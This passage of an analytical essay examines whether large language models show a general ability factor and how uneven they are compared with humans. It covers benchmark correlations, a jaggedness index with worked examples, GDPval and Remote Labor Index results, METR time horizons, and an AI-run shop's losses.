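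An earlier analysis by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors instead of one, but it covered only 29 models. More recent results are mostly consistent with Ilić and Gignac's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 79.4% among leading models. The methods differ slightly, so the percentages are not exactly comparable.

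Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings from any two benchmarks agreed. The median correlation was 0.79 when the two benchmarks belonged to the same category and 0.68 when they didn't. Knowing which of two models is better at programming therefore helps us guess which is better at mathematics almost as much as a second mathematics test would.

The tests themselves explain some of the difference between models and people. Those that Ilić and Gignac used had a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired or bored, so luck affects their scores less. When they looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human test battery, since none measured spatial ability. People's scores correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 when all the tests are verbal. Because their range of tests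 was narrow, Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor artificial general intelligence, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only what a model has learned in training.

A single factor also misses some differences between models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, identifies a second, much smaller component that distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks over many steps but weak at vision and mathematics. This component, named after Anthropic's Claude models because they tended to have this profile, was only borderline statistically significant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates every model with a single number that predicts most scores well, but acknowledges that the real abilities probably have more dimensions.

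### Why the factor means less for models than for people

Correlations between test scores don't reflect how hard the tests are for people. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test, and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a test of reading clock faces. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if nearly everyone can read a clock, the fourth model is very good at mathematics and very bad at something a child can do. A strong general factor means that the best model at mathematics is probably the best at reading clocks too, but not that a model which matches human experts at mathematics can read a clock as well as an ordinary person. We would need this second claim to infer general intelligence from an expert story or proof, and Mitchell denies it.

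Models' scores can also rise together for reasons that don't apply to a sample of people. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on the last, train their models on much the same text, and know which benchmarks the public will judge them by. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI also notes, so including both old and new ones makes the correlations look stronger. In Krakauer's main analysis, of 19 models on five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variance, and still 77% after he removed the general improvement over time.

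The remaining correlation between fields could come from how much money and care went into each model. Children at well-funded schools may do better at both French and swimming without French helping them swim, and a rich company can train its model on more material from every field. We could infer little from such a correlation about a narrow system, such as one trained only on fiction, or David Cope's program, which wrote music in the style of Chopin and could do nothing but compose.

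Kearns (2026) goes further in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing from the scores of 4,395 models that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of adjustable parameters. A standard analysis of his data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. When he included size in the analysis and let scores rise along a curve rather than a straight line, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

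This weakens the case for a general factor less than Kearns suggests. When he used the curves without size, he got almost the same three factors, so the dominant factor must have disappeared mainly because of the curves. Size accounted for only 47% of the variation in the original factor. His model made smaller errors on average when predicting scores on held-back tasks, but the improvement over the main alternative was small enough to be due to chance. He is still right that size is a cause of models' scores that researchers testing humans have never had to deal with.

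Krakauer also found that the share of variance due to the general component later fell, from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 77% among models from the middle of 2024. On a slightly shorter list of benchmarks, it fell to 64% when models trained to reason at length before answering arrived. He thinks developers had begun to specialise. But the first two figures are based on only seven models each and the last on four, and he accepts that he can't confirm a second factor statistically. Models released within a few months of each other also tend to be closer in ability, and some had nearly reached the maximum on the older tests. Both can weaken correlations even without specialisation.

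He also argues that skills trade off against each other beneath the general component. When he subtracted that component, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction would produce almost exactly this result by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model with a high remainder on one benchmark must have low remainders on others. If the five remainders have similar spreads, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. Two of the other three correlations were clearly positive (competition mathematics with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with programming), and the third was close to zero. This hints at two groups of skills, but the data cover only 19 models.

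### Measuring unevenness against people

To find out how a model compares with people across different tasks, we need human scores on the same tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do this at Google DeepMind. They call a model jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the usual human pattern. For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

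z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i.

So a z of 1 means one human standard deviation above the human average. They suggest limiting each z to a range such as −3 to 3, because a model that multiplies large numbers perfectly would otherwise swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's own z values over N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄)² ).

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid puzzles. The human average on the AIME is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so its z is −1.02.

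| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between their z values. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so its index fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues say the example only illustrates the method and they don't especially recommend these two benchmarks.

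The example also shows how much the index depends on the choice of people and tests. Students have to qualify for the AIME, so its average comes from unusually good young mathematicians, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. Suppose typical adults averaged one correct AIME answer, with a standard deviation of one (both figures are invented). Gemini 2.5 Pro's z would then be above 12, and even after cutting it to 3, the same model's jaggedness would be 2.01 instead of 1.50.

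Both tests also have a maximum score. A model that answered every AIME question correctly would get a z of 2.50, and one that solved every puzzle would get 1.57, so a perfect model would have a jaggedness of about 0.47. When a model is close to the top of one test, improving at the other will usually make it look less jagged, even if its real lead in mathematics is still growing.

A model can have a jaggedness of 0 by being equally bad at everything, so Morris and colleagues also want to know its floor, the level it reaches across all its abilities. They think the floor determines how close a system is to AGI, but that strengths above it may have large effects on society long before the system reaches AGI.

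Unevenness can also appear within a single kind of task, where an average would hide it. In one of Mitchell's examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant remarks like this made several models do much worse on problems they could otherwise solve. In 2025 they again found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations. Those models are now old, but giving people the same test would still be useful today, because irrelevant details sometimes mislead people too.

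### Single documents and whole projects

Paid work is a broader test than a mathematics competition. The Yale Review quotes OpenAI's statement that the leading models of the time were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts". The statement is based on GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their real work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's finished document with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert just under half the time. By December, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

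The Remote Labor Index, which the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including animations, product designs, architectural plans and small video games. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client asked for. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at the launch, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

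The two scores measure different things, so one should not be subtracted from the other. In GDPval a tie counts in the model's favour, and the human document may be mediocre. A model can also win most comparisons and still ruin one document in twenty. The tests also differ in subject. Many of the freelance projects need a file that looks or sounds right, such as a video or a 3D model, and a system that writes well may be unable to detect that its own animation is broken.

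The length of a project probably matters at least as much. Suppose a project has ten parts and a system does each part acceptably 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, it will get all ten right less than 3% of the time (0.7^10). The real figure would be higher, because failures tend to cluster on hard projects and a careful worker checks and repairs her work before sending it off. But the calculation shows how a system could do most single tasks well and still hardly ever deliver a finished project. So an editor impressed by a model's three-thousand-word story should be cautious about commissioning an illustrated book from it.

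All these scores date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The scores are good evidence that success on single documents doesn't guarantee success on whole projects, but they don't show how large the difference is now.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, directly measures how the length of a task affects whether a model succeeds at it. It records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. From the results it estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. Length here means the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

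In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% horizon was only about 3 hours.

METR fits a curve on which each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same number. If we take 16 hours as exact, the odds rise from even at 16 hours to 4 to 1 at 3 hours, a factor of about 1.8 for each halving. On the same curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 27 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 4 minutes. The last figure is very rough, because it lies far from the two estimates used to fix the curve. But an employer who needs 99% reliability will be able to use the model only for tasks much shorter than 16 hours.

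METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. If a test has few tasks longer than that, results on two or three of them can change the estimate a lot, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best treated as a lower limit. The shorter horizon is safer to use because it is well within the range of the tasks. We can't infer much about other kinds of work from either horizon, since a model may be able to program for much longer than it can manage a budget without going wrong.

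### A shop in San Francisco

Running a business means doing many fairly easy jobs for months. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 reports that an AI put in charge of a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in the first four months. It fell behind on the rent and approved its employees' requests for leave without enough thought.

The loss alone is weak evidence. New shops often lose money in their first months because the owner has to pay for stock and fittings before there are many customers, and a human manager with the same budget and premises might have lost as much. The reported mistakes are more informative. Most people find paying the rent on time and checking who is free to work on Saturday much easier than proving a theorem. An AI system could probably explain how to do both tasks, but the one managing the shop didn't do them reliably alongside its other work.

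A single shop can't show what other models would do. The same article describes an example, published by OpenAI, in which newer systems show better judgement about when to involve a person. OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older one worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and handed over a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into, as a sensible designer would. But OpenAI chose the example, and asking one good question doesn't show that a model could remember the rent for a year.

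### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

AI systems have clearly improved in their weakest areas. Gemini went from well below the human average on the coloured-grid puzzles to above it in one generation. The best scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games also rose steeply within six months of the benchmark's release. AI can now do a good part of the easy things it couldn't do in 2025.

The best abilities have improved as well, which makes it harder to say whether the gap between the best and the worst has changed. Suppose a model's z rises from 2 to 6 in mathematics and from −1 to 1 in managing a project. Its jaggedness rises from 1.5 to 2.5, but if we cap each z at 3, as Morris and colleagues suggest, it falls from 1.5 to 1.0. After the recent proofs, a z of 6 in mathematics no longer seems far-fetched.

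Morris and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet measuring jaggedness. They expect models to stay jagged, but accept that this may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever it was bad at. The general factor can't show whether models will stay jagged, because they could all share the same weakness and still rank in the same order on every test.

Whether a system has general intelligence depends less on how far its best ability improves than on whether its worst abilities have reached the human range. A very uneven model, exceptional at mathematics but ordinary at running a shop, might still meet a definition of AGI that requires only ordinary competence at each. To check whether a model's weakest abilities have reached the human range, researchers would need to give each new model and a fixed sample of people the same wide set of tasks, including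 some that last for weeks, and publish the lowest scores along with the average.
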